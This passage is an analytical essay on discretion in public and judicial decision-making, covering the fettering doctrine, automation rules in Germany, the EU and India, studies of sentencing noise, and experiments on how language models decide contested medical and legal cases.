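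The House of Lords ruled against the company. Lord Reid said that a department with many similar applications will naturally develop a policy, perhaps one precise enough to be called a rule. He saw no problem with this as long as the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", and the officials had listened to British Oxygen, though they had not changed their minds.

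This approach is a compromise between Aristotle's view and Schauer's. Officials get most of the benefits of a rule, and an applicant with an unusual case can still ask for an exception. An official's signature alone isn't enough, because a letter would be unlawful if the official who signed it had refused to consider the application. But officials don't have to weigh each case afresh, so an applicant with nothing new to add can lose under a policy that somebody else settled years ago.

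### Germany's ban on full automation

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, usually marked by "may". A margin of assessment is an authority's freedom to judge whether the conditions are met, in areas where courts review that judgment only lightly. Examination marks and appraisals of civil servants are standard examples. In the late-filing rule, "good cause" is the condition and "may" gives the discretion. But in German law, a vague condition doesn't by itself create a margin of assessment. For example, a trading authority must ban an "unreliable" trader, but courts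 decide for themselves whether the trader was unreliable. They treat the question as having a correct legal answer, much as Dworkin would. So a decision can require a lot of judgment and still fall outside the part of section 35a that protects discretion.

Requiring a legal provision fits the argument from authority closely, because it lets lawmakers decide whether to automate. Separate provisions in tax and social-benefits law permit automation when nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. This condition is closer to Aristotle's concern about unusual cases.

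Section 35a comes closer than any other rule in this area to making automation depend on whether the law leaves a choice open, but it bans only full automation. If software recommends refusing a permit and an official approves the refusal, the ban doesn't apply, because a person has taken part. A court might refuse to count a mechanical click as a human decision, but the section doesn't specify how much thought the official must give the decision. It therefore guarantees that a person takes part in discretionary decisions, but in practice that person may do little more than sign.

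European data-protection law restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Although a person at the bank was involved, the Court focused on what had determined the result. Similar reasoning could apply to an official who almost always follows a recommendation, though it remains unclear how often the official would have to follow it.

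### Risk scores in Wisconsin

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American case on algorithmic advice to a judge. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

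Loomis argued that the score violated due process because the company kept its method secret, so he couldn't check it, and because the program compared him with groups of people instead of assessing him individually. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. They must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also include warnings about the secret method, the lack of a completed validation study in Wisconsin, and research suggesting that such tools overestimate the risk that minority offenders pose.

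The requirement to give independent reasons is an attempt to protect judgment itself, but those reasons show only that a sentence is defensible. Most criminal files contain facts that could support several sentences, so a judge can find independent support for one after the score has suggested it. The written reasons can't show that the judge would have chosen that sentence over the other defensible ones without the score. Loomis's judge later said that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. He may have been right, but neither he nor the appeals court had a way to find out.

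Ferrari and colleagues attribute some of American courts' caution about AI to early experiences with risk-assessment tools. They report that Brazil has banned courts from using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

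Article 14 does not yet apply to court tools. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes courts. Systems already in use by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

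The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of software that will count as high-risk, including software that analyses a case and drafts the reasoning and decision, and software that picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply. A tool like Learned Hand's would almost certainly be covered in a European court, but a keyword search of case law would not. The document exempts a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft seems to have missed, without suggesting how to answer them. The judge has already decided, so the program only improves completed human work. In these examples, it matters whether the judge decides before the software is used, so they come closer to protecting judgment than the wording of Article 14 does.

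Article 14 mostly protects an overseer's power to reject an AI system's output. An overseer who can reverse an output can do more than sign off on it, and the clause on automation bias addresses the risk that a formal power will go unused. But the provider only has to enable overseers to stay aware of that bias. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether overseers resist bad advice, and it doesn't mention showing them other permitted answers. It aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a lawful and harmless recommendation that quietly settles an open question may not count as a problem under it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warned that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

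### India's draft court rules

India has the most detailed proposal specifically for courts, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). A committee headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha prepared it, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The court published it in June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. Soon afterwards, a lawyers' group urged caution about using AI in the courts (LiveLaw, *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*, 2026). In late November, the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft. They would take effect only when the Chief Justice of India, or of a state's High Court, issues a notification.

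Many of the provisions are about responsibility. The officer who uses an AI system is solely accountable for the decision and can't blame the software for a plainly wrong one. Courts may not reach an outcome "solely" on the basis of AI output. These provisions ensure that a human is accountable, but that would be true even of a judge who signs whatever the tool suggests. Officers must also take reasonable care to verify the accuracy of AI output, unless they record their reasons for not doing so. But checking the output for accuracy wouldn't reveal an alternative that it left out.

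Under other provisions, AI output on how to decide a case or sentence an offender is advisory and "subject to independent judicial evaluation". The draft also bars unexplainable systems wherever they could materially affect someone's rights, and it defines explainability to include the weightings behind a recommendation. If a tool reported these weightings accurately, a judge could see how heavily it had counted the earlier missed deadline against the builder, and could disagree. But a language model can produce a plausible account of its weightings that doesn't describe how it reached the answer.

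The draft also bans risk scoring for any purpose, including bail, so the use of COMPAS in Loomis's case would be illegal. There are good reasons to distrust risk scores, such as bias and the unfairness of punishing people for predictions. But the ban is an odd way to protect discretion. As in the bail example, a score leaves the judge to set the threshold, while a recommendation doesn't. Yet the draft would allow a tool to recommend a sentence as advice, provided that a human reviews the recommendation and the court has approved the tool for that use.

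The draft generally favours AI. It requires courts to look actively for useful tools, and anyone who restricts one must give written reasons. But a judge who adopts a recommendation in an ordinary case doesn't have to explain why the alternatives were worse. Schwartz supports the draft's emphasis on human primacy but doubts that formal authority is enough, because a signature on an order doesn't show whether the judge recognised how much choice the law had left.

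### An official who always agrees

Suppose a council "may" give grants to households in hardship. Over a year, an officer decides 500 applications and follows an AI assistant's recommendation in every one. Whether this breaks the fettering rule depends on how the officer came to follow them all.

If the officer always does what the software recommends and tells applicants there is no point in writing in, the decisions are unlawful. The officer has refused to listen, which *British Oxygen* forbids, and has handed the decision over, as the housing minister did in *Lavender*.

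If the officer reads and considers every application and agrees with the usual answer each time, the decisions are lawful. The rule requires the officer to be willing to depart from that answer, but not to do so any particular number of times.

The case is harder when an officer is willing to listen but reads only the assistant's summaries. One applicant looks solvent because of a joint account, but explains in her letter that her former husband controls it. The summary gives the balance and omits the explanation, so the officer never learns that she had something new to say. In a 2005 English case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister can take into account only what the minister actually knows, so a briefing that omits something the law requires the minister to consider can make the decision unlawful. The applicant could use that argument only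 if she found out what the summary contained.

The rule helps least when the officer reads everything and is persuaded by the assistant's reasoning every time. The officer's mind is still open in the legal sense, because being persuaded isn't refusing to listen. The applicant therefore has no complaint under *British Oxygen*, even if a well-written analysis has made the other permitted answers hard to notice.

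The assistant's consistent tendencies may also amount to a policy that nobody wrote down. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit and could argue that its cylinders deserved an exception. An applicant whose claim fails because the model gives little weight to irregular income doesn't know there is anything to argue against. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The Court reasoned that people need to know the policy to make their case under it. It is uncertain whether judges would extend this to a tendency that the council itself hasn't noticed.

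The record of 500 agreements could help distinguish these situations. Suppose that 50 of the applications were contested cases, and that an officer deciding alone would have matched the assistant in 80% of them. If the cases are independent, the chance of matching it in all 50 is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, so the assistant was almost certainly influencing the results. At a matching rate of 98%, the chance is 36%, and the perfect record would be little evidence of influence. The inference therefore depends on how often the officer would disagree without help. Measuring that would require officers to decide some cases before seeing any advice.

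An applicant who challenges a refusal usually has only her own file, which gives sensible reasons for the decision. To show a pattern, she would need a record of what the assistant recommended and what the officer did in other cases. India's draft would require each court to keep a register of its approved AI systems, their purposes, audits and incidents, but not of how often anyone rejected their advice.

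## The case for consistency

Suppose the council refuses a woman a hardship grant, and she learns that a neighbour with the same income and debts applied in the same week, saw a different officer and got one. The council can give sensible reasons for each decision but not for the difference between them, because only the officer was different.

The case for consistency is that a state should treat like cases alike, and a change of official doesn't make two cases unlike. Yet officials who read identical files often reach very different results. An AI model with fixed settings gives the same answer to the same file, whoever asks. It is also easier to test for bias than a judge is, as Learned Hand's founder argued. Its defenders argue that if the model is about as accurate as a typical official, everyone is treated more fairly when officials follow it, and that this may hold even if the model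 is slightly less accurate on average.

### The same file and different results

Until 1987, a US federal judge could usually impose any sentence up to a high statutory maximum, and appeals courts rarely interfered. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) tested how judges used this freedom. They sent 50 judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same 30 reports on convicted defendants over six weeks. Twenty of the reports came from real cases and represented the courts' ordinary work.

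In one extortion case, the sentences ran from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. Excluding the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case still left that disagreement in 12 cases. Judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as much as the others.

Partridge and Eldridge accepted that judges may have taken less care because they were sentencing on paper and nobody would serve the time. Parole also reduced the differences in practice. In the extortion case, the defendant would have become eligible for release after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. But parole did nothing for a defendant who went to prison when another judge would have chosen probation.

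Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein used a larger study as a leading example in their book *Noise* (2021). In that study, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues interviewed 264 federal judges and analysed the answers of 208. Each judge sentenced 16 invented bank robbers and fraudsters based on seven facts, such as age, criminal record and the sum involved. The average prison term was seven years. Two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by more than three and a half years on average, according to *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), an essay by the three about their book.

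A judge in court gets far more than seven facts, and a judge who answers an interviewer has nothing at stake. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoided both problems by using a Polish judicial exam. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read the same court file of over 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the sentence, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Experienced judges might agree more than these candidates, though experience made little difference in the 1974 study.

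Asylum decisions may vary even more. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared about 140,000 decisions by American immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88%. Across the country, female judges granted asylum in 54% of their cases and male judges in 37%. Differences between the judges' cases could explain some of the variation, but they can hardly explain a gap of 83 percentage points between two judges who hear people from the same country in the same court. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge may have to return to a country where they face prison or death.

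Variation like this isn't peculiar to courts. Examiners who mark the same essay and nurses who assess the same emergency patients disagree too.

### Bias, noise and total error

Mean squared error is a common measure of how far a set of judgments is from the truth. It is the average of the squared distances between each judgment and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average, measured by their standard deviation.

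Each error equals *b* + *d*, where *b* is the bias and *d* is the difference between that judgment and the average judgment. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The values of *d* average to zero by definition, so the middle term disappears when we average over all the judgments. That leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In slides from the National Academies, one set of estimates has a bias of 3.16 and no noise, and another has no bias and a noise of 3.16. Both have a mean squared error of 10. A court that reduces its noise therefore reduces its total error, even if its bias is unknown and stays the same.

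To apply the same equation to exam marks, suppose human examiners give an essay one mark too many on average, with a standard deviation of three. Their mean squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. A model that always gives two marks too many has an error of 2² + 0² = 4. A student with a single paper should prefer the model, although its bias is twice as large.

If nine examiners mark the paper independently and the school averages their marks, the humans become more accurate than the model. Averaging *n* independent judgments leaves the bias unchanged but divides noise² by *n*, so the human error falls to 1 + 9/9 = 2. The model gives the same mark nine times, so its error stays at 4. The two methods tie at three examiners, and with four or more the humans have the lower error. Few schools can afford nine examiners per essay, but much the same thing happens when nine different examiners each mark one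 of a student's nine papers, because generous and harsh marks partly cancel out in the final average. Consistency is therefore worth most where a single decision settles the matter, as in criminal sentencing, where a defendant usually gets one sentence from one judge and there are no other judgments to average it with.

The example conveniently assumes that the examiners make independent mistakes and that the model marks every paper two marks too high. If the examiners tend to misjudge the same papers in the same direction, averaging their marks helps less, and at a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the average of nine examiners is only as accurate as the model. The second assumption means that a school that noticed the model's error could remove it entirely by subtracting two marks. A real model might be accurate on short essays and mark long ones four marks too high. If half the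 essays were long, its average error would still be two marks and it would still give the same paper the same mark every time, but its mean squared error would be 8, and subtracting two marks from every essay would only halve it.

### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts. Level noise comes from differences in judges' overall severity. Pattern noise comes from their different reactions to particular crimes and defendants. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions on the same case from one day to another. If the parts are independent, their squares add up:

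noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

For instance, Judge Alvarez gives a burglar one year and a fraudster five, while Judge Brandt gives them five years each. Brandt averages five years and Alvarez three, and this difference is level noise. The judges are four years apart on the burglar and agree on the fraudster, whereas a difference in severity alone would put them two years apart on both. Alvarez is also especially lenient towards burglars, which is pattern noise. Level and pattern noise each contribute 1 to a total noise² of 2. If Alvarez would have given the burglar two years on another morning, that would add occasion noise.

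In the 1981 study, differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms. Differences in judges' overall severity accounted for 21%, and the other 34% came from interactions, mostly because judges gave different weight to the same fact. The type of crime produced the most disagreement of this kind, probably because judges differed over how serious fraud was compared with bank robbery. Each judge saw each case once, so Clancy and colleagues could not separate occasion noise from the rest.

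Partridge and Eldridge had also found that almost all judges were harsh in some cases and lenient in others. A chief judge who persuaded the harshest colleagues to ease off would therefore probably leave most of the noise in place. A model that every judge followed would remove all three kinds of noise.

### Sentencing guidelines before and after *Booker*

The United States has already tried to enforce consistency in federal sentencing without AI. A commission created under a 1984 Act of Congress wrote guidelines that took effect in November 1987. Judges used a table with the seriousness of the crime on one side and the defendant's record on the other. Each of its 258 boxes listed a sentencing range whose top was about 25% above its bottom, and judges could go outside that range only in limited circumstances.

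Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so judges in the same courthouse get a similar mix over time, and differences in their average sentences come mainly from the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, found that the expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback also found a modest improvement. The judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% ten years later, according to the summary in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* by Yang (2013). But Grunwald (2015), in *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, describes a study in which the differences between judges doubled in two of three districts.

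These gaps of a few months can't be compared directly with the three and a half years in the 1981 study, because they are differences between judges' average sentences. Two judges can have the same average and still disagree about every defendant. Comparing averages captures level noise but misses most pattern noise, so these studies don't show how much of the larger problem the guidelines solved.

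In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines as advice, and two rulings in 2007 gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Yang linked over 600,000 defendants to their judges and found that the differences between judges then doubled. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

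TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, later compared the judges within 159 federal courthouses. In seven courthouses the judges' median sentences were identical, and in five they differed by more than five years. So the binding guidelines probably made judges more alike. But Congress also introduced many mandatory minimum sentences in the same period, which makes the guidelines' effect harder to isolate.

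The rules had serious drawbacks. They gave almost all the weight to the crime and the criminal record, so judges had to give similar sentences to people who differed in other important ways. Anderson and colleagues described this as possible "unwarranted uniformity". The commission also deliberately made sentences harsher. Much of the judges' discretion passed to prosecutors, who could affect the sentence by choosing the charge and, unlike judges, didn't have to explain their choice in open court.

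Applying a rule consistently also means repeating its mistakes in every case. The guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, a ratio that mostly affected Black defendants and that the commission itself later criticised. Because of that ratio, Derrick Kimbrough faced a range of 19 to 22½ years. His judge thought the ratio was wrong and gave him 15 years, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2007. When the guidelines were mandatory, a judge who disagreed with the ratio would have had to apply it anyway.

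In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges have an interest in their own discretion, but some supporters of the guidelines changed their minds too. Stephen Trott, as a senior Justice Department official, had urged the commission in 1987 to leave judges little discretion. In 1994, by then a judge, he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease".

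Supporters also hoped that less discretion would reduce the influence of racial prejudice. The evidence is mixed. A literature review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes a study that found no convincing evidence that *Booker* had widened the gap between Black and White defendants' sentences. But the federal sentencing commission had reported that demographic differences in sentencing were smaller when the guidelines were binding.

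Grunwald weighs the benefit of more consistent sentences against the harm of sentences that fit the crime less well. He was challenging Justice Harry Blackmun's remark in a death-penalty case that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness." Grunwald simulated sentences for a set of equivalent crimes and assumed that judges had been right on average before sentencing guidelines, which favours Blackmun's view. He then varied how much the guidelines shifted the average sentence and how much they narrowed the spread. The narrower spread often did more good than the shift did harm.

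The error equation gives a similar result. If the standard deviation falls from six years to five, noise² falls from 36 to 25, so the guidelines reduce the total error as long as they shift the average by less than about 3.3 years. That limit is high only because the starting spread is wide. If the standard deviation fell from two years to one and two-thirds, the same proportional improvement, the limit would be only 1.1 years.

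### China's similar-case searches and deviation warnings

China's courts now use software to enforce consistency. Chinese judgments don't generally bind later courts. But since July 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar past cases in several situations, such as when the rules are unclear or when a case is going to their court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges. If the search turns up one of the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, the judge normally has to rule in line with it. Judges may use other similar judgments as a reference.

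Some courts, including those in Jiangsu province, have added deviation warnings. The software compares a draft judgment with the results of similar cases, and if the draft falls outside the usual range, it alerts the judge and sometimes the judge's superiors. The Supreme People's Court encouraged these warnings in a 2022 opinion, but said that AI may only assist judges, who remain responsible for their decisions.

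There is a good case for these warnings. They can catch a mistake before it becomes a judgment, and they can expose a ruling obtained by bribery. They also leave the judge formally free to depart from the usual result. But a judge whose superiors can see the warning has a strong reason to conform, whether the draft was careless or well reasoned.

The software also uses past sentences as its standard. The American commission published its ranges, and judges and defence lawyers could argue that the ranges were too harsh. If China's past sentences for some crime are two years too long, a deviation warning makes new sentences more consistently too long and discourages any judge from correcting the mistake.

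The permitted range may also narrow without any legislature deciding that it should. Suppose that sentences follow a bell curve, that the software flags any sentence more than two standard deviations from the average, and that judges move every flagged sentence to the edge of the range. The standard deviation then falls by about 4%. If the software recalculates the range from those results, the next range is narrower, and judges would gradually lose discretion.

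### Judges who already follow a formula

People who resist this kind of uniformity often assume that a human judge weighs every case afresh. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each decision, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or set an amount the defendant had to pay before release.

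For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has missed court before. They found all the trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one, and set aside the cases that all of these trees got wrong, about 18% of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a single tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

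Removing the hardest cases first makes that fit look better than it is, but the researchers had a reason for doing so. They read the records of 100 such cases, and every one involved a clerical error, a charge in another county, or some detail that the court's database didn't contain, such as how violent an assault had been.

The magistrates followed different formulas. In the researchers' models, Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger, which is a large amount of pattern noise. Across matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

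The second figure is odd because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people who each refused that often at random would agree 71% of the time. Either some magistrates release defendants far more often than others, or the matched cases weren't typical of the caseload. The matching also relied on recorded facts, so some "similar" cases will have differed in ways the magistrates could see, but that affects both figures and doesn't explain the difference between them.

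*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found something similar in 18,937 French rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model did, although the general model had 20 to 100 times as much data.

If 21 magistrates are already using 21 formulas, moving to one formula would take away less individual attention than critics fear. Whether a young defendant's age helped or hurt him would also no longer depend on which magistrate was sitting that day. Manchanda and colleagues don't want to replace the magistrates, and the cases they set aside are a good reason to keep them, because in many of those cases the magistrate knew something important that the database lacked. A language model that read the full record of the hearing could use some of that information too, so these cases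 are a better argument against a simple formula than against AI in general.

### Does noise need a right answer?

The error equation measures error against a correct answer. An essay may have a correct mark, and a bail forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. But if Hart was right, a contested case has no correct result, so there is no error to reduce. Calling the variation "noise" then assumes that it is a defect. Dworkin thought such cases do have right answers, but the equation could use them only if people could agree on what they were. Grunwald accepts that any figure he picks for the ideal sentence is arbitrary.

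The 1981 study is good evidence for this objection. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what they mainly wanted each sentence to achieve, and a majority named the same purpose in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation gave shorter ones. The law at the time let judges choose among these purposes. Some of what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count as pattern noise was therefore disagreement about why we punish people, and more careful judges would still have disagreed about that.

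Defenders of consistency can reply that their complaint doesn't depend on there being a right answer. Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity as a departure from the principle that a sentence "shouldn't depend on which judge" the defendant gets. Anyone can apply that test by comparing two sentences, without knowing the ideal one. In a UChicago News podcast, Sunstein described a system with harsh and lenient judges as a lottery for defendants.

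An equal chance of drawing the lenient judge doesn't give a defendant who draws the harsh one a reason for his heavier sentence, though a critic might say the equal odds make the lottery fair. If Brandt sends a man to prison and Alvarez would have given him probation, the court can explain why prison was a permitted sentence, but not why he should serve it when the next defendant, who did the same thing, goes home. This reply seems right to the extent that the two cases are alike. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* sensibly warns that a difference between judges' sentences doesn't by itself prove unwarranted disparity.

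The reply has a limit, though, because any uniform answer would satisfy it, even a ten-year sentence for every burglar. Equality can require a court to treat every late filer with the same excuse alike, but it doesn't determine whether the court should rule as Alvarez would or as Brandt would.

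## How language models decide cases that divide experts

If one assistant advised both Alvarez and Brandt about the late filing, it might side with the same judge every time, or it might side with each some of the time, as a divided bench would. Most tests of legal and medical AI can't show which, because they use questions with known answers. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 use questions that have no agreed answer, and the most thorough comes from medicine.

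### Fifty medical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical cases that each end with two recommendations a reasonable doctor could make. In one psychiatric emergency, the doctor can hold the patient in hospital involuntarily, which may keep the patient safe but overrides their wishes. Medical ethicists often analyse such cases with four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). They deliberately leave the four unranked, so a doctor, much like Hart's judge with legal principles, has several principles to apply and no agreed weights for them.

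A language model drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature, and physicians did the final screening. Two of them reviewed each draft, the second without knowing the first's verdict. They rejected 60 of 110 drafts and edited about half of those they kept. The cases leave no obvious third option and make it hard to put off the decision.

The researchers gave each of the 50 cases to 12 leading models ten times, at a temperature of 1, and told each model to answer as an experienced physician and choose one recommendation. This produced 6,000 answers. Twenty-five American physicians also answered each case once, without seeing one another's choices.

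To compare the two groups, the researchers used entropy, which measures how evenly a set of answers divides. If a share *p* of the answers goes to one recommendation, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical and 1 when they split five–five. It rises steeply at first, so a nine–one split scores 0.47 and a seven–three split scores 0.88.

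Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, so their median entropy was zero. Six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, did so in about three-quarters of the cases or more. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which is equivalent to an 18–7 split among 25 people. A model that chose between the answers in those proportions would give ten identical answers only about 4% of the time.

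The models' answers did not vary more in the cases that divided the physicians most. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the entropy of its answers and that of the physicians' answers across the 50 cases. The average was −0.005, and the highest was only 0.29. A doctor who asked a model the same question ten times to see whether the answer changed would therefore learn almost nothing about whether colleagues would disagree.

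The instruction to choose might explain some of this, so the researchers removed it and tested ten models again. About 99% of the replies still recommended one of the two options, and the models were as consistent as before.

The explanations were more balanced than the choices. The researchers calculated the share of relevant principles the model mentioned on each side of a case, then averaged the two shares. If two principles favour holding the patient and two favour discharge, an answer gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for mentioning three of them. The models averaged 0.86. A doctor who reads such an answer will usually find the main considerations against the recommendation, but won't learn from it that seven out of 25 colleagues would have acted on them.

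### One doctor or twenty-five

The physicians' median measures disagreement among 25 people, while each model's median measures its disagreement with itself. Because each physician answered only once, the study can't show how often a doctor would change their mind on a second reading. A doctor with firm convictions might also score zero if asked repeatedly. In Kahneman and his co-authors' terms, the models had little occasion noise, whereas the physicians' figure combines all three kinds of noise. The experiment shows that asking one model many times is like asking one doctor many times, and it can't replace asking many doctors.

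Chandak and colleagues also tried to work out which doctor each model resembled. For every case, they recorded whether each recommendation promoted a principle (+1), violated it (−1) or did neither (0), and subtracted one recommendation's score from the other's. They then assumed that the log-odds of choosing the first recommendation are a weighted sum of these differences:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*ₐΔₐ + *w*ᵦΔᵦ + *w*ₙΔₙ + *w*ⱼΔⱼ

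The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Suppose one recommendation is to respect a patient's refusal of treatment and the other is to override it for the patient's own good. The difference is 2 on autonomy, −1 on beneficence and zero on the other two. A doctor who gives autonomy and beneficence a weight of 0.5 each has log-odds of 0.5 and respects the refusal 62% of the time. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the log-odds are −0.7 and the figure drops to 33%. The researchers estimated the weights from the actual choices, then rescaled them into shares that sum to 100%.

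On this measure, most models were within the normal range for physicians. Eight of the 12 were no further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) all gave autonomy much less weight, between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. The average distance between two profiles was 0.100 for models and 0.114 for physicians, a difference well within sampling error. With only 12 models, though, this is weak evidence that the two groups are equally diverse. Two hospitals that bought different models might therefore give noticeably different advice, but within each hospital, every patient with the same dilemma would tend to get the same recommendation.

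These profiles are less secure than the entropy results because they depend on how the cases were labelled, while the finding that models repeat themselves does not. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, any two of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average. With the new labels, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles, although mostly the same models remained closest to and furthest from the physicians.

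Both results have other limits. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from American academic medical centres, who spent an hour on 50 difficult cases. In practice, doctors can also phone a colleague or talk to the family again, which the two-option format rules out. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models.

### Following the law more closely than judges

Legal experiments test whether a model responds to the law, to sympathy for one of the parties, or to both. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Each participant reads about either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, and about a lower court decision that either follows precedent or departs from it. The facts come from a real case at the international tribunal for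 the former Yugoslavia, and law students had also done the exercise, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The law students had shown the same pattern, and the judges the opposite one. Posner and Saran tried prompting the model to decide more like a judge, with little success. They called it a formalist, meaning someone who applies legal rules strictly, even if the result seems unfair.

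They did not conclude that the model was the better judge. They argued that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would do harm. They also pointed out that GPT-4o had decided much as the students did, and that nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals.

But the comparison with students doesn't show that the model judged worse than the judges. Students know the rules but lack experience, and experience might teach a judge when a rule will do harm. It might also teach a judge that rulings in favour of a likeable party are rarely reversed. Showing that the model did worse would require evidence that the judges were right to depart from the rules, and one simulated appeal can't provide it.

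The same two researchers later gave GPT-5 a harder exercise, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In the original version, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The issue was choice of law, meaning which state's law should govern an accident with links to more than one state. Some American courts apply a rule, which points to the state where the injury happened, and others apply a standard, which points to the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann varied the law, its form (rule or standard), and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

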